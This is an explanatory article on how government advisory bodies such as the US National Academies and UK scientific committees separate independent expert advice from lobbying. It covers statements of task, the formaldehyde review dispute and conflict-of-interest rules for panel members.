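# How advisory bodies keep independent technical expertise separate from lobbying on contested technologies

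## What is an advisory body, and how does its work differ from lobbying?

An advisory body is a group of experts that gives a government findings or recommendations but has no power to decide. Governments turn to such groups when a decision depends on technical knowledge that officials lack, such as whether a pesticide harms bees or how much radiation a worker can safely absorb. *A Typology of Scientific Advisory Committees* reports that the US government used 916 federal advisory committees in 2006, and that the World Health Organization (WHO) had 47 expert advisory panels in 2014, along with numerous other committees and temporary groups.

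Lobbying is trying to influence a government decision on behalf of an interest or a cause. A chemical company lobbies when it presses a ministry to keep its product on sale, and so does a campaign group that presses for a ban. Advocacy is a broader term for arguing for a chosen outcome, whether paid or unpaid. The company and the campaign group are both interested parties because they gain or lose by the decision, and a government agency can be one too.

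A lobbyist starts from a desired outcome and looks for evidence that supports it, while an advisory panel is supposed to start from a question and report whatever answer the evidence supports, even one its funder dislikes. The quality of the evidence does not distinguish the two, because lobbyists often employ good scientists and cite sound studies. Whether a panel can follow the evidence in this way depends a good deal on who created it, who funds it and who can abolish it.

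### The main forms

A national academy is a self-governing society of elected scientists, engineers or doctors that also advises government. The members choose their own successors, so no minister can dismiss them. Governments can influence academies mainly through funding, which some provide as a subsidy and others as payment for one study at a time.

Standing government committees are much closer to the people they advise. A department or a statute sets the committee up, the department pays for it, and ministers or officials usually appoint the members. A clear example is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the White House. According to *Public advocates, private advisors*, the federal government provides nearly all of the council's funding, and its charter allows unsolicited advice only with the government's approval. But the study also cites the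 argument that public money spares a committee from raising private funds from people with a stake in its advice.

Ministers can also dismiss the members they appoint. In October 2009 the British Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, sacked David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Nutt had given a lecture that questioned government policy and compared the risks of cannabis and ecstasy with those of alcohol and tobacco. Nutt thought he was describing relative harms. Johnson defended the dismissal by saying that a chief adviser could not be "stepping into the public field and campaigning against Government decisions", as quoted by the campaign group The Christian Institute. Two other members resigned after the dismissal, as Chemistry World reported in *Former ACMD senior chemist Les King would join new independent drugs committee*.

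A one-off commission answers a single question and then disbands. The department that wants the answer often controls the commission closely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Canadian federal departments helped choose the members of their temporary expert groups, set the terms of reference and collect the material for the groups to assess. *Mobilization of science advice by the Canadian federal government* also reports that the departments took part in ending a member's participation or disbanding the whole group.

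Legislative offices, such as parliamentary libraries and research units, work for the legislature rather than for ministers. The legislature creates them, pays their staff and can close them. This gives them some independence from the executive, but not from whoever controls the legislature's budget.

Governments close advisory bodies more often than they dismiss advisers, and a body can disappear without a public quarrel between a minister and an adviser. The Institute for Government's *Government and academia* (2026) lists several British bodies that departments reshaped or dropped as priorities changed. The government launched the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018, aiming to establish it in law, but renamed it in 2024 and absorbed it into a department in 2025. The AI Council, set up in 2019, stopped meeting in 2023.

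*Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* draws on interviews with 35 senior WHO staff. One theme in the interviews was that a fully independent committee needs autonomy from whoever convenes or funds it, from the institutions that employ its members, and from whoever receives its advice. Few bodies come near that standard, and most government committees advise the same department that funds them.

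### How the US National Academies work

The best-known attempt to put some distance between adviser and government is the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private nonprofit institution in Washington. Congress chartered the first of the three academies, the National Academy of Sciences, on March 3, 1863. The charter obliges it to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report upon any subject of science or art" whenever a government department asks. The historian Daniel Kevles recounts its first century in a lecture printed in Olson's *The National Academy of Sciences at 150* (2014). Joseph Henry, an early president of the Academy, had at first opposed its creation because he feared that politicians would use it for partisan ends. He therefore established a tradition that the Academy would not volunteer advice. It also took no government subsidy. Both choices protected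 its independence but left it with little to do. The government made two requests in Henry's ten years as president, and only eight between 1890 and 1913.

In 1916, during the First World War, the Academy created the National Research Council after a formal request from President Woodrow Wilson. The council could draw on experts from universities, industry and government who were not Academy members. Two years later, Wilson rewrote a draft executive order so that the council, as a private body, would have no authority over federal science agencies. The council became the arm that runs the studies. The National Academy of Engineering followed in 1964, and the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, in 1970.

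Most of the money for this work comes from study contracts. The *Report of the Treasurer for the Year Ended December 31, 2021* (2022) lists payments from government and other sponsors for studies and similar activities as one of the National Academy of Sciences' two major sources of income. A sponsor is the agency, legislature or donor that requests or pays for a study. The federal government supplied about 85 percent of the Academy's funding in fiscal 1997, or $145 million, according to *Federal Research* (1998) by GAO, the congressional audit office. The National Research Council spent $189 million in 2025, and its direct work depends mainly on the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Department of Energy, according to Zhang's *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (2026). The council has lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from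 1,200 to 1,000, and President Trump and other Republicans have since proposed ending its federal funding. An academy that depends on contracts can't easily do without its largest sponsor, though it can refuse others.

A study of how federal agencies write the Dietary Guidelines for Americans shows how a request becomes a report. Before anyone picks a panel, staff and board members of the National Academies agree with the sponsor on the cost, the duration and a statement of task, which sets out in writing the questions the panel must answer. The executive committee of the research council's governing board must approve all of this. The Academies then choose a panel whose expertise and balance fit the task. The dietary panel had to examine how the Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services had responded to recommendations the Academies made in 2017. *Evaluating the Process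 to Develop the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2020-2025* (2022) records that the panel drew up its own key questions, collected documents from the two departments and held two open sessions. Under the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, a panel's draft then goes to outside experts whose names the panel does not know. They check, among other things, that the draft answers the statement of task without going beyond it and that the evidence supports each conclusion. A monitor judges whether the panel has dealt with their comments. The Academies can release the report only after that review, and the sponsor cannot see it sooner.

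The sponsor helps write the question and funds the work, but cannot edit the answer. Openness rules add a further check. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires most meetings of government advisory committees to be open to the public, and a separate 1997 provision, Section 15, sets openness and conflict-of-interest rules for Academies advice that agencies use.

### The Royal Society and the British committees

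In Britain, the Royal Society, the national academy of science, offers advice without waiting for a request. "Influencing" is one of the five priorities in its strategic plan for 2022 to 2027, and in *Advising policy makers* it describes building relationships with ministers, members of parliament and civil servants. Much of that effort concerns the science system itself, including longer-term research funding and easier movement of researchers across borders. The Society's own Fellows stand to gain from these policies, so this work is hard to distinguish from lobbying as defined above. On climate or biodiversity, the Society can fairly claim to be closer to an adviser, so ministers have to distinguish between the two kinds of paper it sends them.

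UK government departments get most of their routine technical advice from scientific advisory committees, which work under the government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021). Under the code, a committee should not represent the views of outside stakeholders, even if a member was appointed for expertise gained among them. Members serve as individuals, so a toxicologist from industry does not represent that industry. Government officials should generally not be members.

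The same code also shows how close these committees remain to their departments, which fund them, usually set their terms of reference and commonly supply the secretariat that drafts the papers and minutes. Under the code's norms of conduct, however, advisers may communicate their advice publicly even when it appears to contradict government policy. Ministers should not criticise or reject advice before it is published, and a minister inclined to reject it should normally meet the committee's chair first. Departments should apply all of this guidance "where possible", so it would have strengthened Nutt's argument in 2009 but might not have saved his job.

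### Brokers and advocates

The design of an advisory body gives little guidance on what its advisers ought to do. In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, Roger Pielke, a US scholar of science policy, describes four roles an adviser can take, and his terms are now widely used. To illustrate them, suppose a regulator must decide whether farmers may plant a maize variety engineered to survive a weedkiller.

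A pure scientist would publish research on how maize pollen travels and take no interest in the regulator's decision. A science arbiter answers the regulator's factual questions, such as how far the pollen carries or whether the plant's new protein resembles a known allergen. An issue advocate tries to narrow the regulator's choice, often to a single outcome. The seed company's toxicologist who urges approval and the ecologist who urges a ban are both issue advocates. An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out what the regulator could do and may add options that nobody had raised. The broker explains the probable consequences of each option, which here could be refusing, approving with a buffer strip between fields, approving for five years with monitoring, or approving with compulsory labels.

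In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke regards open advocacy as fundamental to a healthy democracy. He objects to a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who presents a preference as though it followed from the science. In the maize case, this could be an expert who reports that the evidence requires a ban but really objects to corporate ownership of seed, or one who reports that it requires approval out of a general conviction that farming needs new technology. Pielke also thinks committees make better arbiters and brokers than individuals do, because no one person knows everything relevant or is free of bias.

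Peter Gluckman, then chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister, draws a simpler distinction in *The role of evidence and expertise in policy-making* (2018). An advocate wants a particular outcome, while a broker presents knowledge in a form as free of values as possible and leaves the weighing of values to the policymaker. The broker's work includes telling a government what experts agree on, what they do not know, and how large the gap is between the evidence and the conclusion drawn from it. Gluckman prefers to make no recommendation. He gives genetically modified crops as one example of a dispute in which people argue about science because that is easier than arguing about values, and he warns that pushing more science at people with a different world view may make matters worse. A broker on the maize panel would therefore have to tell the regulator that part of the dispute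 is about values rather than pollen.

Few advisory bodies follow this fully. Consensus reports from the US Academies typically include recommendations, according to the front matter of the National Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017). In Pielke's scheme, a panel that recommends one course acts as an advocate, because it narrows the choice. The panel therefore has to defend its recommendation on procedural grounds, by showing that it answers the sponsor's question and that nobody fixed it beforehand. The National Academies accordingly refuse work that appears to be advocacy or to have a foregone conclusion. They also undertake to avoid projects that would require value judgements, but this is harder to reconcile with making recommendations, since almost any recommendation requires weighing one consequence against another.

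### Is there a line to hold?

Pielke bases his scheme on a contrast between two kinds of decision. If a tornado is approaching, people in a hall share a goal and need facts about where and when it will strike. If the same people are debating whether to permit abortion, no amount of facts will make them agree. He argues that experts do harm when they treat the second kind of decision as if facts could settle it.

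Sheila Jasanoff, a leading figure in science and technology studies, rejected the contrast in her review of the book for American Scientist (2008). She argued that the boundary between the two kinds of question moves as knowledge grows. High-carbon habits once looked like a lifestyle choice, but climate research has made them closer to a tornado. Collecting and sorting information also involves values from the start. For the maize, somebody must decide which harms to test for, which existing crop to compare it with, and how much evidence of safety is enough. That last decision depends on whether one would rather approve a harmful crop by mistake or refuse a harmless one.

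Jasanoff also objects to the idea that experts serve the public best by widening choice. She cites Britain's 1984 Warnock report, which concluded that regulated research on human embryos was permissible only up to the age of 14 days. The report narrowed the options and, in her view, helped calm a conflict over values.

These are good objections to any claim that a panel can deliver pure fact, but they are weaker objections to separating advice from advocacy as a working rule. A contributor to *The Myth of Objective Scientists* in Issues in Science and Technology defends the distinction between answering questions that evidence can settle and arguing for an outcome, but accepts that policy questions evidence cannot settle should be decided democratically. Jasanoff herself grants that dispassionate inquiry in expert committees may have enormous virtue, if the committees pass democratic tests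 of balance and fair representation. Her Warnock example also supports this reply, because the 14-day limit worked as a rule even though people negotiated it.

The British code has a modest version of this rule. When a committee offers a range of options, it should distinguish those that reflect different interpretations of the evidence, those that reflect uncertainty in the evidence, and those that depend on social, ethical or economic considerations. A panel on maize, for example, would separately list two interpretations of the pollen data, the unknown long-term effect on weeds, and the question of whether shoppers are owed a label. Critics could then see how the panel had classified each item, even if they disagreed.

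## How can a body tell a real request for advice from a search for support or delay?

A panel can follow the British code carefully when sorting its findings and still be misused, because people ask for advice for different reasons. One minister may need to know something before deciding. Another may have already decided and want experts to agree in public, and a third may hope an inquiry will delay the decision until after an election. All three could send identical letters. An advisory body cannot see motives, so it has to judge a request by how it arrived, how it is worded and what the asker could do with the answer.

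### How a question reaches a panel

In the United States, most questions, including those from Congress, reach the National Academies through a contract with a federal agency. Blair (2006), in *Science and Technology Advice to Congress*, explained this arrangement to a House committee while running the National Research Council's engineering and physical sciences division. Congress had mandated about 25 of the roughly 200 reports the council produced each year, either in a law or in its accompanying report language, but an agency still had to sign and fund a contract for each. Procurement often took six to nine months before work could start. The average study took 18 months, although the Academies finished one widely cited report on climate science in a month.

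Blair thought the contracts helped keep the work relevant and that having many sponsors helped keep it independent. The slow pace also makes an academy convenient for anyone who wants to postpone a decision. Whether a lawmaker proposes a study in good faith or bad, the regulator may wait a year or two.

Foundations, states and individuals can pay for studies too. The National Academies' *Program Sponsors* guide lists, as one reason to sponsor a study, that a nonprofit may want to raise awareness of the science behind an issue. That is a respectable aim, but most campaign groups would describe their work similarly. The National Academies now promise to assess whether each sponsor is suitable for the project and for the institution as a whole, and to avoid sponsors that people may see as advocates for a policy outcome.

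British ministers request much of the outside advice they receive, according to Civil Service World's *How do ministers go about seeking advice from outside Whitehall?*, which adds that nobody can be sure why they often prefer one source to another. A minister who is free to choose the adviser can choose one who is sympathetic or slow. Requests to a standing committee are usually agenda items. Defra's *SAC handbook 2021* (2021), which covers the science advisers at the UK environment department, describes what looks like a typical compromise. The department and the committee discuss the agenda, and the department's chief scientific adviser and the committee's chair make the final decision together.

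Finally, a body can start a study without being asked. The Royal Society's *Putting science and engineering at the heart of government policy* (2009) cites the Society's early warning about ocean acidification as an example of advice on an emerging problem. In most countries academicians choose their own topics more often than governments do, according to INGSA's *The Role of National Academies in Science Advice to Governments*, the record of a 2017 workshop held by an international network of government science advisers. Participants thought that an academy that sets its own agenda protects its independence but drifts away from the problems ministers are working on. Nobody has promised to read a self-initiated study, and opponents can say that the academy chose the topic because of the conclusion it would produce, a complaint the US Academies faced over their climate work in 2025.

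### Negotiating the statement of task

The bargaining over a commissioned study happens before a panel exists. The governing board's executive committee must approve the topic and scope before the sponsor receives a formal proposal. According to EPA (2016), a file from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the committee often changes the proposed task and work plan, and occasionally turns a study down.

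A sponsor cannot edit the report, so one that hopes for a particular answer has its best chance of getting it while the question is still being worded. If a panel discovers halfway through that it has the wrong question, any substantive change to the question needs internal approval and the agreement of every sponsor under the National Academies' current principles.

Blair gave Congress an example of how much the wording of a request can affect the advice. If lawmakers asked after a major blackout how to make the grid more secure and reliable, the Academies would assemble experts, review what is known about the system, and deliver specific engineering and operational recommendations. If lawmakers instead asked what would follow from several possible futures for the industry, from a national, centrally controlled grid to full deregulation of wholesale and retail electricity, the Academies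 would need a considerably different group of people. That group might never agree on a recommendation, because choosing between those futures involves trade-offs and value judgements that engineering cannot settle.

Blair's point was that Congress needs both kinds of study and that the Academies were built for the engineering kind. But in the same example, a power company that fears a break-up should much prefer the question about reliability, which takes the structure of the industry as given. Even a wholly independent panel will answer that question by recommending better equipment and procedures. Every sentence in its report may be correct, and the company can still tell Congress that the nation's leading experts studied the blackout and did not recommend restructuring. Nobody needed to pressure the panel, because the wording of the question had already ruled that recommendation out.

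The INGSA workshop suggested that officials and academics meet to define the question together. This should produce a more useful question and let the experts object to a loaded one. But the officials also get another chance to slant the question, which is a reason to have someone outside the meeting, such as the Academies' governing board, approve it.

### Three uses of expertise

In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, the political scientist Christina Boswell asks why governments pay for research that they then ignore. In the early 2000s the British civil service was spending about £1.4 billion a year on policy-related research, yet policy on crime, welfare or migration often went against the findings, even those the same departments had commissioned. The usual explanations are that elections get in the way, officials lack the time or skill to absorb research, or researchers write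 about the wrong things. Boswell points out that each of these might explain why a department ignores a report, but none explains why it then commissions another.

She answers that the research has other uses. An organisation may use expertise instrumentally, to solve a problem and improve its results. It may use expertise to gain legitimacy, because an agency that visibly consults experts looks competent and can better defend its budget and territory. Or it may use expertise to substantiate a position it already holds and defend it against opponents. In the case of the genetically modified maize, a regulator who wants to know how far the pollen travels is using expertise instrumentally. A new food agency that appoints an eminent panel while it fights an older ministry for control of biotechnology is seeking legitimacy. A minister who has already promised to approve the crop and wants a report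 to quote in parliament is seeking substantiation.

Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, also predicts when each use is likely. Organisations that the public judges by their results tend to use knowledge instrumentally. Those judged mainly by what they say and decide are more likely to want it for legitimacy, especially if they feel insecure. Expert backing becomes valuable when people disagree about a policy but accept that evidence should settle the disagreement. Disputes over technology often meet both conditions, since a product's makers, users and opponents all tend to argue in terms of safety data. An advisory body in such a dispute should expect some of the people who ask for advice to want support for a position they already hold.

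Boswell proposes some visible signs of each use:

| | Solving a problem | Gaining legitimacy | Backing a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the research covers | Areas where the organisation wants to improve its results | Whatever the people it must impress think proper | The points in dispute |
| Decision-makers' interest | Close, with arrangements for passing findings to them | Slight | In topics and helpful findings, but not in methods |
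| Publicity | No particular interest | Wants its use of experts widely known | Publicises what helps its case |

These signs are hypotheses supported by one case. Boswell tried them on the European Commission's immigration department, which she chose because both the department and the subject made symbolic uses likely, and she called the exercise a first "plausibility probe". Her study shows what to look for but cannot establish how common each use is. The signs are also easier to recognize afterwards than when a request arrives.

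The three uses do not include delay. The INGSA participants came closer to describing it when they warned policymakers against handing over their "too-hard" problems until these seem to disappear into a bureaucracy. They could not say whether officials do this deliberately or the system is just badly run. To a panel, delay would look much like a search for legitimacy, with plenty of attention to its appointment and very little to its findings.

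### What British committee members report

*Politicians in white coats?* (2018), a study of scientific advisory committees in Britain, provides some evidence on how often governments misuse their committees. It used a 2015 survey of the experiences and attitudes of 338 members of 46 committees to compare three accounts of what such committees do. In the traditional account, scientists are "on tap" and supply technical advice that improves policy. In the second, members negotiate policy and temper the science with political concerns. In the third, the committee lends respectability to decisions that ministers have already made. Each account implies something different about how a committee's agenda is set, how its members deliberate and how they influence policy.

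The evidence fits the traditional account fairly well. Members could largely give scientific advice without having to anticipate wider policy constraints, and they rarely found the government steering them towards a politically desired conclusion. This is decent evidence against the view that departments control what their committees conclude.

It is weaker evidence about who chooses the questions. An adviser on tap answers other people's questions, so a committee could fit the traditional account even if its department picked every item on the agenda. The Defra arrangement, in which an official shares the final decision with the chair, would also fit that account.

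Self-reports have further limits. Members may never hear about the topics that officials left off their agenda. They can tell whether somebody pressed them to change a conclusion, but not whether the minister had made up his mind before they met. They also have some incentive to see themselves as independent. Boswell's scheme suggests another difficulty, because a department that wants legitimacy gains most from a committee that it visibly leaves alone. Members would therefore expect to see no steering whether the department needs their answer or only needs the committee to exist.

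Commissioned research, where a department pays for a particular piece of work, seems to involve more pressure. Page (2013), in *There is sufficient evidence to suggest Whitehall is leaning on researchers*, found strong evidence that government leans on the researchers it hires, but little systematic effect on their conclusions. Page attributes this limited effect to disincentives within academia and to the research administrators inside government. If that is right, a sponsor's choice of question is a greater danger than its later attempts to change the answer, and one that neither researchers nor committee members are well placed to notice.

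### Four tests

An advisory body can still apply some practical tests before it accepts a request. Three of the tests below have a basis in the National Academies' published rules, but the test of whether a decision is pending is an inference.

A real request for advice is usually tied to a decision. The body can ask what the decision is, when it is due, and what the asker would do differently depending on the answer. An official who needs the advice should be able to reply in a few sentences. The National Academies' principles contain no such requirement, though the INGSA workshop came close by advising academies to favour issues on which a government could act. The exception is early warnings, which would be of little use if they had to wait for a ministry to ask. No ministry was waiting for the Royal Society's warning about ocean acidification, for example.

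The asker should also have the power to act on the advice. This is established practice, at least on paper. In their principles for work done for the research community, the private sector and others outside the federal government, the National Academies call for a study to have a sponsor "or other decision maker who can act on our advice". A request from a campaign group or trade association with no decision to make would fail this test unless someone else was ready to act on the result. The test does not cover whether the decision-maker then follows the advice.

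Evidence must be able to answer the question. The Academies refuse work when the evidence base is insufficient, and they also ban foregone conclusions. Recognising a foregone conclusion in a politely worded request is harder. One way, again an inference rather than a rule, is to ask the sponsor what finding would change its mind.

Last, the body must be free to publish a result that the sponsor dislikes. The Academies will not sign an agreement that impedes their standards or the norms of science, and they will not withdraw or revise an approved report, even if the science has since changed. Federal agencies that sponsor a report also have a legal reason not to interfere, because Section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act bars an agency from using an Academies panel's advice if the panel was under the agency's "actual management or control" (Bates, 2024, *American Chemistry Council,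 Inc. v. National Academy of Sciences et al*).

All four tests concern whether an honest answer could be useful. They reveal little about which answer the asker or anyone else wants. Even if a request passes all four, one side of a dispute can still use it against the other, as happened with the US reviews of formaldehyde.

### The formaldehyde reviews

Formaldehyde is used in many manufactured goods, comes from combustion and forms naturally in the human body. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classed it as a probable human carcinogen in 1989. EPA publishes such assessments through its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), and federal, state and local agencies rely on them for information about toxic chemicals. An IRIS assessment does not restrict anyone until a regulator uses it in a rule. But EPA tends to prefer IRIS figures when it writes rules, so manufacturers care a great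 deal about what goes into the assessments.

EPA drafted a new assessment in 2010, and an Academies panel reviewed it. The Center for Public Integrity (2014), a US investigative newsroom, reported that Congress had asked for the review, but Judge John Bates wrote in a court ruling that EPA had. Both may be right, since an agency normally signs the contract for a review even when the pressure comes from Congress.

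The panel's 2011 report found EPA's draft methodologically unsound, too long, repetitive and short of explanation. But the panel's task was to critique the draft, not to decide whether formaldehyde causes cancer. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the chemical industry then used the critique to delay dozens of other EPA evaluations of potentially toxic chemicals.

In August 2014 another Academies report in effect agreed with government scientists that formaldehyde can cause three rare forms of cancer. Cal Dooley, the head of the American Chemistry Council, the manufacturers' trade association, said the industry was "perplexed" that the two reports differed so much. They differed partly because they answered different questions. A badly argued draft can reach a correct conclusion, but a panel that may only review the draft cannot say so. Unlike Blair's hypothetical blackout, this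 was a real case in which changing the wording of the question produced two reports that many readers took as contradictory.

EPA finished a new draft of its formaldehyde assessment in 2022 and went back to the Academies. Chemistry World's *Dispute over formaldehyde toxicity assessment escalates* reports that the draft linked long-term exposure to nasal cancers and myeloid leukaemia. In its task order, EPA asked for a panel of up to 12 experts to judge whether the agency had evaluated the literature adequately and used appropriate methods. The panel was to do this by answering "charge questions" that EPA supplied. EPA told it not to carry out its own assessment of formaldehyde or comment on the IRIS programme more broadly. In its report, published on August 9, 2023, the panel concluded that the evidence EPA had identified supported the agency's findings on hazard and the size of the risk,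 but it asked for some clarifications.

By then the American Chemistry Council had sued both EPA and the Academies. American Chemistry Council (2023) announced the case on July 20, almost three weeks before the report appeared, and said that it wanted the Academies to follow principles of independence, transparency and sound science. It alleged that the panel included epidemiologists but lacked people with a background in industrial toxicology, that some members had past ties to EPA, and that the study director had worked in the IRIS programme and contributed a paper on which the new assessment relied. It also alleged that the Academies had disclosed too little about members and closed meetings, and that EPA had controlled the outcome through the task order. In a separate statement, the American Chemistry Council argued that the "narrow and rigid" charge questions had kept the panel from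 considering contrary evidence, and that the panel had followed EPA in ignoring or dismissing more than 70 key peer-reviewed studies.

Bates dismissed the case in March 2024 without ruling on whether any of this was true. The Academies are a private body, so the court could not issue the type of order the industry wanted against them. The industry also lacked standing to sue EPA, because it had not plausibly shown that the agency caused the alleged faults or that industry members faced imminent harm. On the task order, Bates wrote in passing that an Academies study always starts with some agreement, so the existence of a contract cannot prove control. The task order had also recommended several of the kinds of expertise the industry said were missing. Manufacturers could still raise their complaints later by challenging a regulation that relied on the report. As far as Bates knew, this was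 the first case decided under Section 15, which was then more than 25 years old, so courts have barely tested the rule against agency control.

There is some truth to the view that the industry likes reviews that go its way and sues over the rest. In August 2024 it cited another group of outside experts, EPA's Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, and presented their criticisms as confirmation of "foundational flaws" in both the IRIS assessment and a related evaluation of formaldehyde's risks. In December 2025, when EPA agreed to revisit that evaluation, the American Chemistry Council's *ACC Formaldehyde Panel Commends EPA's Announcement to Strengthen TSCA Risk Evaluation* (2025) again credited the committee's recommendations.

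But the industry's actions are also consistent with a real concern about process. It had tried to get its interests represented on the panel, paid for studies that the panel could consider, and written to EPA and the Academies about the alleged breaches. It sued before it could read the published findings. A sceptic would reply that the industry had seen the membership and the charge questions and could guess the result. The public record does not show which interpretation is closer to the truth, and an advisory body could not have determined this either.

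The complaint about scope deserves more weight than its source might suggest. EPA's 2022 instruction to review the draft, but not assess the chemical itself, resembled the restriction on the 2011 panel. In 2011 that restriction helped the industry, which could treat criticism of the document as doubt about the hazard. In 2023 it helped EPA, because a panel that could not make its own assessment was less able to reach a different conclusion. Each side had little reason to object to the restriction when it benefited from it.

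Both requests would have passed the four tests. EPA had an assessment to finish and the power to finish it, the questions were scientific, and the Academies published both reports. A further step when the parties agree the statement of task might have helped, though this is an inference from the case rather than an established practice. The Academies could ask EPA, the manufacturers and the health groups to put their objections to the question on record before anyone knows the answer. They could also state in the task what a critical report would not mean. In 2011, they could have written that faults in EPA's draft were not evidence that formaldehyde is safe.

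## Who may sit on a panel, and do the conflict rules work?

The manufacturers who sued over the formaldehyde review attacked the panel's members as well as its questions. Complaints about members often mix up conflict of interest and bias. A conflict of interest is a tie, usually financial, that could impair a member's judgement or give someone an unfair advantage. Bias is a prior view or commitment that may shape a member's judgement without any financial tie. The National Academies generally deal with a conflict by keeping the person off the panel, and with bias by adding somebody who sees things differently, so how a complaint is classified can decide whether the person serves.

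### Why the academies have their own law

Until 1997 the National Academies believed that the Federal Advisory Committee Act did not apply to their panels. The Animal Legal Defense Fund and two other animal rights groups sued after the National Research Council kept the public out of a committee's deliberations on a guide to the care of research animals, which it was preparing for the Department of Health and Human Services. In January 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the act covered the committee.

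The ruling would have required a federal official to chair or attend every meeting, with the power to adjourn it, and would have let the public watch the deliberations. The sponsoring agency would also have had to write a charter for each committee, which Academy officials expected to take 6 to 12 months. GAO found that the officials worried most about sponsors gaining influence over appointments and drafts. They also feared that experts would refuse to deliberate in public. GAO asked 12 current and former panel members whether they would serve under that condition. Two said they would, six said it would depend on the topic, and three said they probably would not. The Academies had helped choose the 12, so the survey is weak evidence that experts would refuse.

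The *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997* exempted Academies committees from the general act and added Section 15, which lets the Academies appoint panel members but bars agencies from using a panel's advice unless the Academies meet certain conditions. Besides following rules on documents and meetings, the Academies must publish members' names and short biographies and give the public a reasonable chance to comment. Members must report any relevant conflicts of interest. The Academies must make their "best efforts" to appoint nobody with such a conflict, unless they decide it is unavoidable and promptly disclose it. They must also make their best efforts to ensure that the panel is "fairly balanced as determined by the Academy".

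Those last words leave most of the judgement to the Academies. The general act requires federal committees to balance points of view, but Section 15 omits that phrase. Goozner and Maudlin (2006) pointed out the omission in *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at The National Academies*, written for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a US health-advocacy group. Courts have also barely tested Section 15, so the Academies' own policy matters more in practice.

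### From nomination to appointment

The sponsor, Academy members, outside colleagues and staff suggest possible members. The president of the National Academy of Sciences then selects the candidates, and each one fills in a disclosure form. The National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, revised in January 2025, covers current financial interests and relationships over the past five years. It also covers publications and public statements from the same period, including social media posts, that take a position on an issue central to the study.

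Under the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021), a candidate has a conflict if the panel's work could directly and predictably affect a financial interest held by the candidate or by a spouse, partner or dependent child. Holdings count only if they are worth at least $15,000. Current employment, paid consulting, a board seat or work as an expert witness for an affected company also counts, with no minimum income. Research money from such a company counts too, unless the company awarded it on merit and placed no restrictions on the research or its publication.

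On the genetically modified maize panel, a plant scientist with $20,000 of shares in the seed company has a conflict and normally cannot serve, while a colleague with $14,000 of shares has no conflict. Someone who left the company's advisory board two years ago may serve, but the Academies must publish the connection. The policy excludes people for their opinions only if nothing they learn could change their minds, so a campaigner against modified crops who is open to new evidence may also serve. The panel may then need a member with contrasting views.

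The Academies post provisional members' names online and allow 20 calendar days for public comment. At the first meeting, members discuss their possible conflicts and biases in private. A senior staff member then judges whether the panel has the right expertise and balance, and the president makes the final decision.

The comment period has had some effect. In about the first six months, the Academies received 120 comments, only 13 of them about who was on a committee. Three objected to particular people, and the Academies later dropped one of those candidates. But the process depends on outsiders noticing a problem. Academies staff told Goozner and Maudlin that they appointed too many people each year to investigate each one independently. In 1998 GAO checked a sample of committees and found disclosure forms on file for 93 percent of members, but it did not test whether the answers were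 complete.

Self-disclosure can miss conflicts of interest, as happened on an Academies panel on perchlorate, a rocket fuel component that can contaminate drinking water. In 2003, environmental and consumer groups objected that one member had consulted for perchlorate users. The Academies replied that this work had ended. Some months later, a group representing perchlorate users publicised a new report in which the member and his co-authors called trace amounts harmless, and the Academies forced him to resign.

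A person with a conflict can still join a panel if the Academies cannot find an available person with the required expertise and no conflict. The National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) discloses that they used this exception for two members of a 2025 climate panel. Arthur Lee held Chevron stock, and the company had reimbursed his travel while he mentored its employees. John Wall owned stock in Chevron, Shell and the engine maker Cummins. The Academies had decided that the panel needed recent experience in the oil and gas sector and experience of emissions policy in the automotive industry.

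Whether a conflict is unavoidable depends heavily on how the Academies describe the expertise they need. If a panel must include someone recently from an oil company, many of the candidates will probably own oil shares, and the same problem would arise with experts who own shares in AI companies. The policy's test for an unavoidable conflict also leaves out whether a member could sell the stock.

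### How other bodies handle disclosure

Goozner and Maudlin compared the Academies in 2006 with EPA's Science Advisory Board and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs can be sold in the United States. The table adds the Academies' current policy.

| Body | Ties that members report | What the public sees | Members' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies, 2006 | Current ones | Short biographies and conflicts judged unavoidable | Collected but not published |
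| National Academies, since 2021 | Current conflicts, plus relationships over five years | Unavoidable conflicts and relevant relationships | Publishes relevant statements from the past five years |
| EPA Science Advisory Board, 2006 | Past two years | Nothing about conflicts | Standard form does not ask |
| FDA committees, 2006 | Current ones and some recent work | Waivers, with the type and rough value of each conflict | Not collected |

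In 2006 the FDA published more about financial interests than the Academies did, because Congress had just required it to post its conflict waivers at least 15 days before a meeting. On paper, the Academies now disclose more than either agency did then. The FDA also issues a different waiver, at 27 percent of meetings, for ties that are not legal conflicts but might make a member look partial. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) reports that the FDA has never posted these waivers.

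The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of academies, has a lighter system. Under the policy in IAP (2026), academies get a checklist to use when they nominate panel members but need not return it. The partnership also plans to ask members to sign a simple statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts. The statement will not cover bias, which the partnership considers too subjective to judge.

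### How many members have ties?

The Academies say conflicts are rare. James Hinchman, a senior official of the National Research Council, told The Chronicle of Higher Education in 2017 that the Academies had used about 5,500 experts the year before and that only 14 of them, roughly one in 400, had a relevant conflict.

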